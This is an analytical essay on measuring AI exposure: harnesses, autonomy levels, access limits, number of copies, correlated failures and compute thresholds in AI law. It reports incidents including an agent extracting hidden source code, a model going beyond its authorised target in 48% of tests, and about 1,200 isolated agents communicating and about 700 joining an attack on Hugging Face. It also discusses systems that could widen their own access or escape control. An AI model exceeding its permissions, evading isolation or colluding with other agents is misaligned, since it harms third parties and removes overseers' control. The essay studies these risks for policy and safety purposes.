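As the coumarin example showed, the route of exposure and the speed of absorption into the blood can change the peak concentration in the liver sixty-fold, even when the intake is the same.

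Affordances work somewhat like a route of exposure. The same model's output can reach the world through a chat window or a company's payment system. Approval is more like a barrier to absorption. If a reviewer blocks nine in ten of the harmful actions an agent proposes, a tenth get through.

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a system's absolute capabilities, which are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances, from its contextual capabilities, which are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. A trained model in cold storage has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot, but it lacks the contextual capability until someone loads it.

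The comparison fails in two ways. First, the body can't absorb more of a chemical than it received, whereas a tool can let a system do things it couldn't do alone. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can use a web browser to find a calculator. They count this addition among the model's absolute capabilities, because the definition covers every possible set of affordances. Nobody can test every set, so nobody can measure the administered dose in this sense. Second, an AI agent that meets an obstacle might look for a way around it, which a chemical on the skin can't do.

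### The argument from settings

The case for including the setting in the exposure variable has three premises:

1. The same model weights can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another.
2. A good exposure variable takes different values in those two settings.
3. Training compute and model-level capability scores take the same value in both.

If all three hold, neither compute nor a capability score is a good exposure variable on its own.

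Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known defence of the first premise in *AI safety is not a model property*. They consider a model that writes phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email itself is ordinary and might contain an urgent deadline and a request to click a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

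This supports the first premise but creates a problem for affordances. A marketer and a criminal can use the same chat window, with the same tools and approvals, to write nearly identical emails. Autonomy and affordances are the same in both cases, as is compute. So for misuse, the setting has to include the user and what the user has available. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about biological weapons, where they think the hard steps are getting materials, growing the organism and spreading it.

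Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse and allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some safety measures make sense at the model level. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they also want models to refuse requests for such images. The two sides disagree largely about where to put safeguards, which is a separate question from which variable predicts harm.

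The second premise is a mild form of the screening-off test. It is reasonable unless we treat it as a requirement that a variable must meet to be useful at all. Counting paracetamol tablets is useful even though people absorb different fractions of them. Likewise, a variable that ignores the setting can still rank risks roughly if most systems run in similar settings.

The third premise is true of compute, but only partly true of capability. Every test takes place in some setting, with some set of tools. If testers reproduce the setting in which people will use the system, the score will reflect that setting. But recent results suggest that the error can be very large when someone applies a score from one setting to another.

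### One model in different settings

A harness is the software around a model that feeds it information about a task and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares one model under two harnesses on the same puzzle games, which come without instructions. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so the model can keep using them.

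ARC Prize varied the reasoning effort as well, a setting that governs how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost (rounded), Standard | Cost (rounded), Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
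| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. With the same weights, better memory raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum effort (36 points) and from 17.5% to 98.0% at low effort (about 80 points).

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how easily a difference in harness causes confusion. Press reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had played under the Standard harness. Under that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

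OpenAI had found a similar effect with Sol two months earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

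The same table also gives evidence about the run-time computing budget, the amount of computation a system may use while it works. Under the Standard harness, scores mostly rose with reasoning effort, although no reasoning scored higher than low effort. Spending would be a poor measure of dose here, because the best Standard score came from the cheapest run, while the most expensive run cost nearly twice as much and scored 35.2%. A plausible reason is that a model that has understood a game needs fewer moves to finish it. Under the Provider Adapter, all the scores are too close to 100% to show how much effort matters.

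A harness might affect harm much less, or much more, than it affects these puzzle scores. But the results do show that a capability score measures a model and its harness together. A tester assessing misuse would want to use the best harness an attacker could plausibly build, because users can add their own supporting software after release.

Anthropic released one model as both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, so the two products have the same training compute but give users different access to the model's skills. In some evaluations in 2026, an unintended live connection led to breaches of real organisations during tests that should have been contained.

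### Levels of autonomy

Most proposed measures of autonomy are scales with a few levels. Feng and colleagues define their levels by the role left to the user. The scale in *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), intended mainly for use at ExxonMobil, defines each level by what an organisation allows a system to do. The paper rates capability on a second scale, and that rating limits how much autonomy the system should receive.

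| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Zheng and colleagues: what people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who directs the work | Carry out the task, calling on the agent |
| 2 | Collaborator, who shares the work | Give instructions and act on the agent's advice |
| 3 | Consultant, who gives feedback | Supervise the agent's actions |
| 4 | Approver, who resolves blockages | Set goals and constraints |
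| 5 | Observer, who can only switch the agent off | Set policies |

The same number means different things on the two scales. At level 2, Feng and colleagues' agent carries out some tasks itself, while Zheng and colleagues' agent only advises. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) offers a third scale, which runs from a single automated task to all tasks without oversight and so mixes the range of an agent's work with its lack of supervision. The paper also notes that the field has no standard way to measure degrees of autonomy.

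All three scales rank levels but don't measure the distance between them, so level 4 isn't twice the dose of level 2. An investigator could use such a scale to test whether harm rises with autonomy, but not to estimate how much harm each extra unit adds.

Reversibility complicates even the ranking of agents by autonomy. Zheng and colleagues require a level 3 agent's actions to be approved in advance, reversible, or covered by some way to limit the damage. They consider changes committed to a code repository reversible, since someone can restore the earlier version, but not commands sent to a chemical process. Two agents with equally little supervision could therefore pose very different risks.

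Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. The tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent reaches the required success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, the tester repeats the tasks with increasing user involvement until the agent succeeds, and the help it needed determines its level.

This seems to make the measure depend on capability again. An incompetent agent that never asks for help and deletes the wrong files would fail the unassisted round and receive a low level, even though it acted without supervision. Yet that agent may pose the greatest risk of accidents. The problem is common, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

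Requiring approval can also make an agent seem more controlled than it is. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that earns money unaided with one that needs a simple approval first. If the user reliably clicks to approve, the risks are similar.

### Autonomy in actual use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures what users let agents do. It treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment, shaped by the model, the product and the user.

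One of its measures is turn duration, the time Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Turn duration is an imperfect measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and so appears less autonomous.

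Experienced users grant Claude Code more autonomy than new users when autonomy is measured by approvals, but less when it is measured by interruptions. New users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each step and start watching the work as a whole.

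Anthropic also had Claude rate the risk and autonomy of 998,481 tool calls (individual uses of a tool by an agent) on scales from 1 to 10, then averaged the ratings for groups of similar actions. Automated checks on the health of computer systems and hidden code for stealing access keys both had an average autonomy of 8.0, but their average risks were 1.1 and 6.0, respectively. High autonomy alone therefore does little to predict risk.

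These risk ratings are a model's estimates of what could go wrong, not a count of harms. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest actions were security tests, and its data covers only its own customers. In this data, most use looked fairly safe. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of tool calls, and only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high because the rating process tended to overcount human involvement.

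### Putting access on a scale

Affordances are harder to rank than autonomy. A single permission can cover a great deal, so counting tools, the simplest measure, can mislead. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes one kind of access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The token lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every code repository open to the user. An agent whose only tool is a web browser could have far wider reach.

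Stein instead sorted tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending money. He collected 177,436 public tools that developers built between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over that period.

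How fast this dose grew depends on what one counts. Action tools made up only 36% of the tools published. Download figures covered about a fifth of the software packages that contain the tools, and they measure installations rather than use by agents. Stein warns that the download figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

He identifies five changes that widen what agents can do: from reading to acting, from restricted environments to open ones such as the web, from low stakes to high stakes, from narrow to widespread use, and from tools written by people to tools written with AI. He doesn't combine them into one number, and doing so would seem to require choosing a harm first. An agent that can read and send email has more access than one that can only read it, because the first set of permissions contains the second. But an agent with an email account and an agent with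 a payment card can't be ranked this way, because the email account matters more for leaks and the card matters more for theft.

Once the harm is fixed, a natural unit sometimes appears. Suppose an agent can make payments of up to L dollars each, at most n of them an hour, and a person reviews the payments every T hours. The most it can lose between reviews is

maximum loss = L × n × T.

If an agent can spend up to L dollars per payment, can make up to n payments an hour and is reviewed every T hours, the most it can lose between reviews is L × n × T. With a $50 limit, 20 payments an hour and a review every 8 hours, the maximum is $8,000. L and n describe the agent's affordances, and T describes its autonomy. If a person checks every payment before it goes out, the unreviewed loss is zero however high the limit, assuming the person is paying attention. The formula gives a ceiling on one kind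 of harm but doesn't estimate how likely the agent is to reach it.

### Systems that widen their own access

Any ceiling of this kind assumes that the agent stays within its permissions. Sharkey and colleagues treat capability and affordances as independent in general, but think the two may become correlated in very capable systems. Thieves have more reason to steal such a system, and it is more likely to be able to copy itself out of its developer's control. Even a system confined to a single terminal might persuade the researchers using it to give it internet access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* raises the same worry about users who don't understand what they are granting.

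The correlation can arise without misbehaviour, because people give more access to systems that do good work and AI systems already help build one another's tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of newly published tool packages in January 2025 and in 62% in February 2026.

In the extreme case, a system could obtain any access it wanted, so its initial permissions would add nothing to a prediction of harm that already accounted for its capability and propensity. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) rightly argues that an agent can't misuse a credential that nobody issued, however sophisticated its reasoning. But the agent might find another credential, exploit a flaw in the software that checks credentials, or ask someone for help. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol extract hidden source code during a test, a small example of an agent getting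 at something its testers meant to keep from it.

Greater capability doesn't always bring more of this behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks go beyond their intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while the more capable Astra did so in none. This suggests that a model's propensity to exceed its scope can fall enough to outweigh a gain in capability, but a single test designed and run by the developer is weak evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere.

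Sharkey and colleagues use the term "reachable capabilities" for what a system could do with the affordances it has and any others it could obtain from its current position. For loss of control, reachable capabilities are a better candidate for the dose than granted access, but they are much harder to measure. An investigator can read granted access from a configuration file, but has to estimate reachable capabilities by testing what the system can do and what it tends to do. This makes capability and propensity part of the exposure variable again.

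## Number of running copies and amount of use as the dose

A developer with enough chips can run a million copies of a trained model as easily as ten. Even if each copy has the same skill and permissions, many people would say that running more copies increases the amount of AI. They could mean any of three things.

The number of instances running at once, n(t), changes from minute to minute. Total use over a period is ∫ n(t) dt, measured in instance-hours, although an investigator could count tasks or messages instead. The number of people exposed is the number of different people who interact with the system or its output.

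The highest value of n(t) corresponds to peak concentration, and instance-hours correspond to AUC:

| | 1,000 copies for 1 hour | 1 copy for 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 1,000 instances | 1 instance |
| Total use | 1,000 instance-hours | 1,000 instance-hours |
| Time taken | 1 hour | about 6 weeks |

Neither the number of running copies nor the amount of use shows how many people use the system. A thousand instance-hours could be one person talking to a chatbot for 1,000 hours or 6,000 people talking to it for ten minutes each.

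### Which harms follow the peak and which follow the total

Total use is the natural measure when each task has its own small chance of going wrong and the damage adds up. If one in every thousand answers about tax costs the reader money, a million answers will harm about a thousand people, whether the developer serves them in a day or over a year.

The peak matters when a defence can handle only a limited amount per hour. For example, a bank's fraud team might be able to check 200 suspicious payments an hour, while each copy of a scam program attempts one payment an hour. The team can check every payment from one copy running for 1,000 hours, but if 1,000 copies run for one hour, 800 payments go unchecked. Chloroform given all at once overwhelms the liver's defences in much the same way.

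A slow exposure also gives people time to react. Say an agent has a 1% chance each hour of deleting a customer's records, and its operator shuts everything down within an hour of the first deletion. One copy left running for 1,000 hours will almost certainly delete a customer's records, but probably only once. A thousand copies started together will delete about ten customers' records before the operator responds.

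### The arithmetic of rare failures

The formula for an attacker's repeated attempts also gives the chance of at least one serious failure in N independent runs, where p is now the chance that a run fails:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With a one-in-a-million chance of failure per run and a million runs, the probability P of at least one failure is about 63%. The expected number of failures, N × p, is one. There is a 37% chance of no failures, a 37% chance of exactly one, an 18% chance of two and an 8% chance of more.

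Now suppose instead that the copies share a flaw, so that either all of them fail or none do:

| | Independent failures | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 1 in a million |
| Chance of 1,000 or more | practically zero | 1 in a million |

Correlated failures can be more or less harmful than independent ones. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, a million copies that fail independently are far more dangerous than a million that fail together. But society can absorb scattered failures of the software that hospitals use to calculate drug doses, and might not cope if every hospital's software failed on the same afternoon. The number of runs and the failure rate can be the same whether failures are independent or correlated, so they aren't enough to predict the harm.

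Partial correlation between the copies' failures is hard to detect. If a flaw shared by all the copies accounts for a tenth of each copy's failure probability, the chance of at least one failure is 59% instead of 63%, and the expected number of failures is still one. An operator would see almost the same record as if the failures were fully independent, but there would be a one-in-ten-million chance of a million failures at once. A record of ordinary failures is therefore weak evidence about the rare event that would do the most damage.

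Scale also limits what a developer can learn before release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 queries, but at a billion queries a day it would occur about a thousand times daily.

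In practice some queries are much riskier than others. Jones and colleagues give each query its own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, so the chance of at least one failure becomes

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it rises with n in a fairly regular way:

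−ln Q(n) = c × n⁻ᵏ,

where c and k depend on the model and the behaviour. As an invented example, let k be 0.2 and let the riskiest query in a hundred have a two-in-a-billion chance of causing a failure. The riskiest in 10,000 would then have a chance of about 0.03%, and the riskiest in a million about 4%. Heavier use therefore repeats the familiar small risks and also turns up worse queries.

This is close to a real dose-response relation, with amount of use as the dose. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, the researchers assumed that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, and their forecasts depend heavily on the ten riskiest queries in the test set.

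### Why copies rarely fail independently

Copies of a model share the same weights, so an input that misleads one will tend to mislead the others. Their errors are usually not perfectly correlated, because copies receive different inputs and their outputs are partly random. But one news story or malicious web page can reach thousands of copies within minutes, and a developer's update can change all of them at once.

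*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, describes an update of this kind, in which OpenAI knowingly made GPT-4o more agreeable in 2025. OpenAI reversed the change a week later, after many people found that the model flattered users and reinforced their delusions. The report also states that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. The danger is reduced because each company runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another company.

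Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on one model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the idea that when institutions share a classification model, their errors become perfectly correlated. For example, a good borrower might apply to three banks that each wrongly reject 10% of good borrowers. All three will reject the borrower 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they run the same model on the same file. The average number of wrongful rejections is the same in both cases, but with a shared model they fall on fewer people, who are rejected by all three banks. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) makes the same point about loans, jobs and tickets.

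Using different models helps less than one might hope, because different models can make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) links similar mistakes in language models to a shared developer, architecture or size, and finds that more accurate models also tend to err alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore warns that the number of suppliers may overstate how diverse a set of models is.

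### When copies work together

Copies can also influence one another, which neither independent failure nor shared failure accounts for. The clearest case so far is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them began communicating and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 later joined the attack.

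METR concluded that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some of them risked failing their own task to get information for the rest. Multiplying one agent's chance of success by the number of agents would leave this cooperation out. The number of possible pairs roughly indicates how quickly opportunities for cooperation can grow. Fifty agents, about the number communicating within the first few hours, form 1,225 pairs, while 1,200 agents form 719,400. Increasing the number of agents 24-fold increases the number of pairs nearly 600-fold, though most pairs probably never exchanged a message.

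The dose here could be the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, the 1,200 that communicated or the 700 that attacked. OpenAI chose only the first number, but the same number of agents would presumably have done much less together if the isolation had held. The number of copies that can reach one another seems a better measure than the peak number running or total instance-hours, and it depends on affordances as well as scale.

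Shared weights may have made it easier for so many agents to reach the same decision. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, writes in a summary with the same title that an internal OpenAI model was the main model involved and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Cooperation therefore extended beyond copies of a single model. The investigators had no smaller run for comparison, so they can't show how many agents the attack needed. They also analysed much of the record with AI tools that were often unreliable.

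Copies of a model can interact even when they run at different times. Trout and colleagues describe an apparent feedback loop in early 2023, when users coaxed Microsoft's Bing Chat into playing an "evil" persona and posted the results online. Later conversations drew on those posts, and the persona became easier to bring out. For harms like this, the output of earlier copies that remains available matters more than the number of copies running now.

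### People exposed, and how often

For psychological harm, the relevant exposure is what each person receives. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran the trials that come closest to a toxicologist's design. They studied how people are affected by talking to an AI system that tries to form a relationship with them, for example by joking, simulating emotion, claiming lived experiences and showing personal interest in the user.

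The researchers controlled this behaviour in Llama 3.1 70B with a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity while it processed a conversation. They multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A multiplier of 1 made the model warm and eager to bond, −1 made it cold and formal, and 0 left it unchanged. In a preliminary study of 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with the multiplier, and the replies remained about as coherent as before. The steps on this scale are therefore roughly equal, unlike those on most scales of autonomy.

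In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 adults had one session and answered further questions about a month later. Both trials randomly assigned people to one of the five levels, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who began the four-week treatment, 91% reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between groups.

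The table compares people assigned to the two relationship-seeking levels with those assigned to the two relationship-avoiding levels. Differences are in points on a 100-point scale.

| Outcome in the four-week trial | Difference | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking models |
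| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | – |
| Emotional and social health | No detectable difference | – |

Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate multiplier of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that excessive warmth from a machine puts people off. But belief that AI really is conscious rose steadily with the multiplier, so the curve's shape depended on which response was measured. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and placed the median 2025 model at about 0.28, not far below the level at which the first three responses peaked.

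The number of sessions mattered too. After a single session, relationship-seeking behaviour had no detectable effect a month later on interest in AI companionship or belief in AI consciousness. At the end of the trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. In the four-week trial, 44% did so, and the odds were about twice as high as after one session. The researchers didn't assign people to the two trials at random, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each trial.

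About 23% of participants in the four-week trial came to want the model more while liking it less, which the researchers consider a sign of dependence. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. If the one-in-23 rate held for a million users, there would be about 43,000 additional cases. That is a large extrapolation from paid volunteers talking to one model, and the pattern comes from self-reported ratings, not a clinical diagnosis.

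Kirk and colleagues varied intensity and repetition separately, as testing a rule like Haber's requires. No rule of the form Cⁿ × t with a positive n fits the attachment results. Such a rule gives a higher dose at a multiplier of 1 than at 0.5 for the same number of sessions, but attachment was lower at 1. Hours of use would also fail the screening-off test, because people in all five groups spent similar amounts of time with the model but had different outcomes. The trials can't show whether 20 sessions in a weekend would have the same effect as 20 over four weeks, because everyone in the longer trial followed the same schedule.

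Raising the multiplier also makes a model more likely to tell users what they want to hear, so it is not a pure dose of relationship-seeking. In separate tests, this tendency rose from about 37% at a multiplier of −1.5 to about 89% at 1.5. Some of the effects may therefore come from flattery.

### Why incident counts need a denominator

Outside a trial, evidence about harm mostly comes from incident reports. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that a raw count mixes three things:

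reported incidents = incidents per unit of use × amount of use × share that someone reports.

If reports double while use grows 4.5-fold, and the share of incidents reported stays the same, the rate of incidents per unit of use has fallen by more than half, but the public still suffers twice as many incidents. A person deciding whether to use a system needs to know the rate, while a government planning for the total harm also needs to know the amount of use.

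Those growth figures match the estimates of Trout and colleagues. They combined several public measures into an index of incidents, which grew about 100% a year from 2023 to 2025, and an index of use, which grew about 350% a year. The ratio between them fell by over 80%. With only three yearly data points and a mixture of lawsuits, media reports, banned accounts and content removals in the incident index, this is suggestive at best. (The lead author's company insures AI risks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.)

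The rate of decline depends heavily on which series are used. Media-reported incidents per dollar of business spending on AI models fell by 91% in two years, or about 70% a year. OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message fell by only 12.5% in the one year with data. Better detection increases the number of moderation actions even if users behave no worse, and spending depends on prices as well as use.

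The index of use draws on weekly ChatGPT users, monthly Gemini users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed across the industry, and business spending on model access. User numbers approximate the number of people exposed, which some legal rules also use as a measure, while messages and tokens approximate total use. None of the five series shows how many instances run at once, so outsiders have no good measure of the peak number.

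Driverless cars have better data because California requires companies to report both collisions and miles driven. Abraham and colleagues found that the number of driverless-car incidents in a public database stayed roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while the rate per million miles appeared to fall, though not by enough to rule out chance. The database relies on news stories, which were a poor substitute for mandatory reports. Its monthly incident count had a correlation of only 0.12 with the collisions companies reported to the state.

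Federal crash reports in the US don't include the number of miles driven. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo travel with benchmarks for human drivers. That comparison still depends on matching roads and conditions, since a mile on a quiet street and a mile through a busy junction offer different opportunities to crash. Severe crashes are so rare that showing a difference in their rate would take hundreds of millions of miles.

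Chatbot use has no obvious unit equivalent to the mile. Bad advice might be counted per message, fraud per payment, and dependence per user. The number of incidents, which is the numerator, is uncertain too. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that one of the main public databases includes alleged harms and near misses, and sometimes groups closely related events in one entry.

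### Weak copies and strong copies

Counting copies treats weak and strong systems alike. A thousand copies of a tiny model like Qwen1.5-0.5B would count as a thousand times the dose of one copy of GPT-6 Astra. But if the small model has no chance of completing an attack, the chance of success after a thousand runs is still zero, since 1 − (1 − 0)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0. In discussing Anthropic's Mythos model, Trout and colleagues make the related point that a single release can change the risks insurers face by giving agents new abilities, even if nobody runs more of them.

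The objection is weaker when the harm needs little skill. Ten thousand copies of a mediocre model could flood a government consultation with fake comments about as well as ten thousand copies of a better one. Cooperation can also make up for some lack of individual ability, as the Hugging Face incident showed, though those agents were already highly capable.

A count of copies or hours is most informative when the model and its setting stay the same, much as milligrams are useful for comparing doses of the same chemical. To add up copies of different models, an investigator would first have to weight them by capability, and the right weights would probably differ from one harm to another.

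## What compute-threshold laws assume about the dose

Legislators who want to regulate the riskiest AI models need a quantity that companies can calculate and officials can check, and most have chosen training compute. A law with a compute threshold applies extra duties to models trained with more than a stated number of operations.

The EU's AI Act is the most developed compute-threshold law. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines elsewhere as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce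 systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

| Rule | Compute line | Revenue test | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
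| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Illinois' SB 315 also includes a revenue test. Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply and perhaps roughly how widely people use its products, but it is a poor measure of dose. A well-funded start-up with no revenue yet could train a model as dangerous as a large company's and still avoid California's heaviest duties.

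In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on these rules, with an annex on how to count training compute. The guidelines use a much lower figure, 10²³ operations, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, gives the draft figure as 10²². The Commission raised this threshold tenfold within a few months, before the rules had begun to apply.

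The Commission has been slower to change the 10²⁵ threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Luca Bertuzzi, MLex, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare local companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) cites an internal note that made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold. The amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*), and since 2 August the Commission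 has been able to fine developers who break them (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

### Rival measures in Annex XIII

When the Commission considers designating a model that is below 10²⁵, it has to consult a list of criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The list includes most of the candidates for the dose of AI:

| Criterion in Annex XIII | What it measures |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | An input to training compute |
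| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Partly an input to training compute |
| (c) Training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use | Training compute |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as biological sequences | The kind of model, not an amount |
| (e) Benchmarks, level of autonomy, available tools | Capability, autonomy and affordances |
| (f) Impact through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Organisations using the model |
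| (g) Number of registered end-users | People exposed |

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) observes that only one of the annex's criteria is connected to compute, although the Act's central presumption rests on it. That slightly understates the role of compute, because the annex also covers parameters and training tokens, and their product largely determines compute. The annex doesn't weight the criteria, so it doesn't specify how many users would make up for weak benchmark results. It also has no criterion for the number of copies of a model running at once.

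Criterion (e) combines three variables that can change independently. The European Commission says in its FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it is designated. But a customer can connect new tools the day after the Commission assesses the model, so a designation based on tools would have to assume a typical or worst-case set of them.

To help apply these criteria, the EU's Joint Research Centre (2025) published six studies by outside experts, whose views are not official policy. One report in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring high-impact capabilities directly. It condenses models' scores on a varied set of benchmarks into a few numbers using principal components analysis, a statistical method for summarizing correlated data. The Commission could then compare a new model with the most advanced ones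 without knowing how much compute any of them had used, though the usual problems with benchmarks would remain.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) addresses the criteria on users and focuses on harms such as political bias. A chatbot that tends to argue against a certain policy might barely influence any one person but could shift public opinion across millions of conversations. The model needn't be especially capable, so neither compute nor a benchmark would identify it. Röttger and colleagues think such harms are less severe than a catastrophic misuse of advanced capabilities but are almost certainly happening already.

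They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and propose counting users who send it more than N requests in a set period, such as a month. Companies that offer the model through an app or website would report their own users, because the developer may see only one customer when thousands of people use that customer's app. A regulator would add up the reports. A model's status could therefore change from month to month, which can't happen when its status depends on a fixed count of training operations.

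The definition excludes people who only encounter a model's output or decisions, since including them could mean counting nearly every internet user. This is practical, but it leaves out some of the people most at risk. If an employer uses a biased model to rank 10,000 job applicants, the model's reach includes the recruiters but not the applicants.

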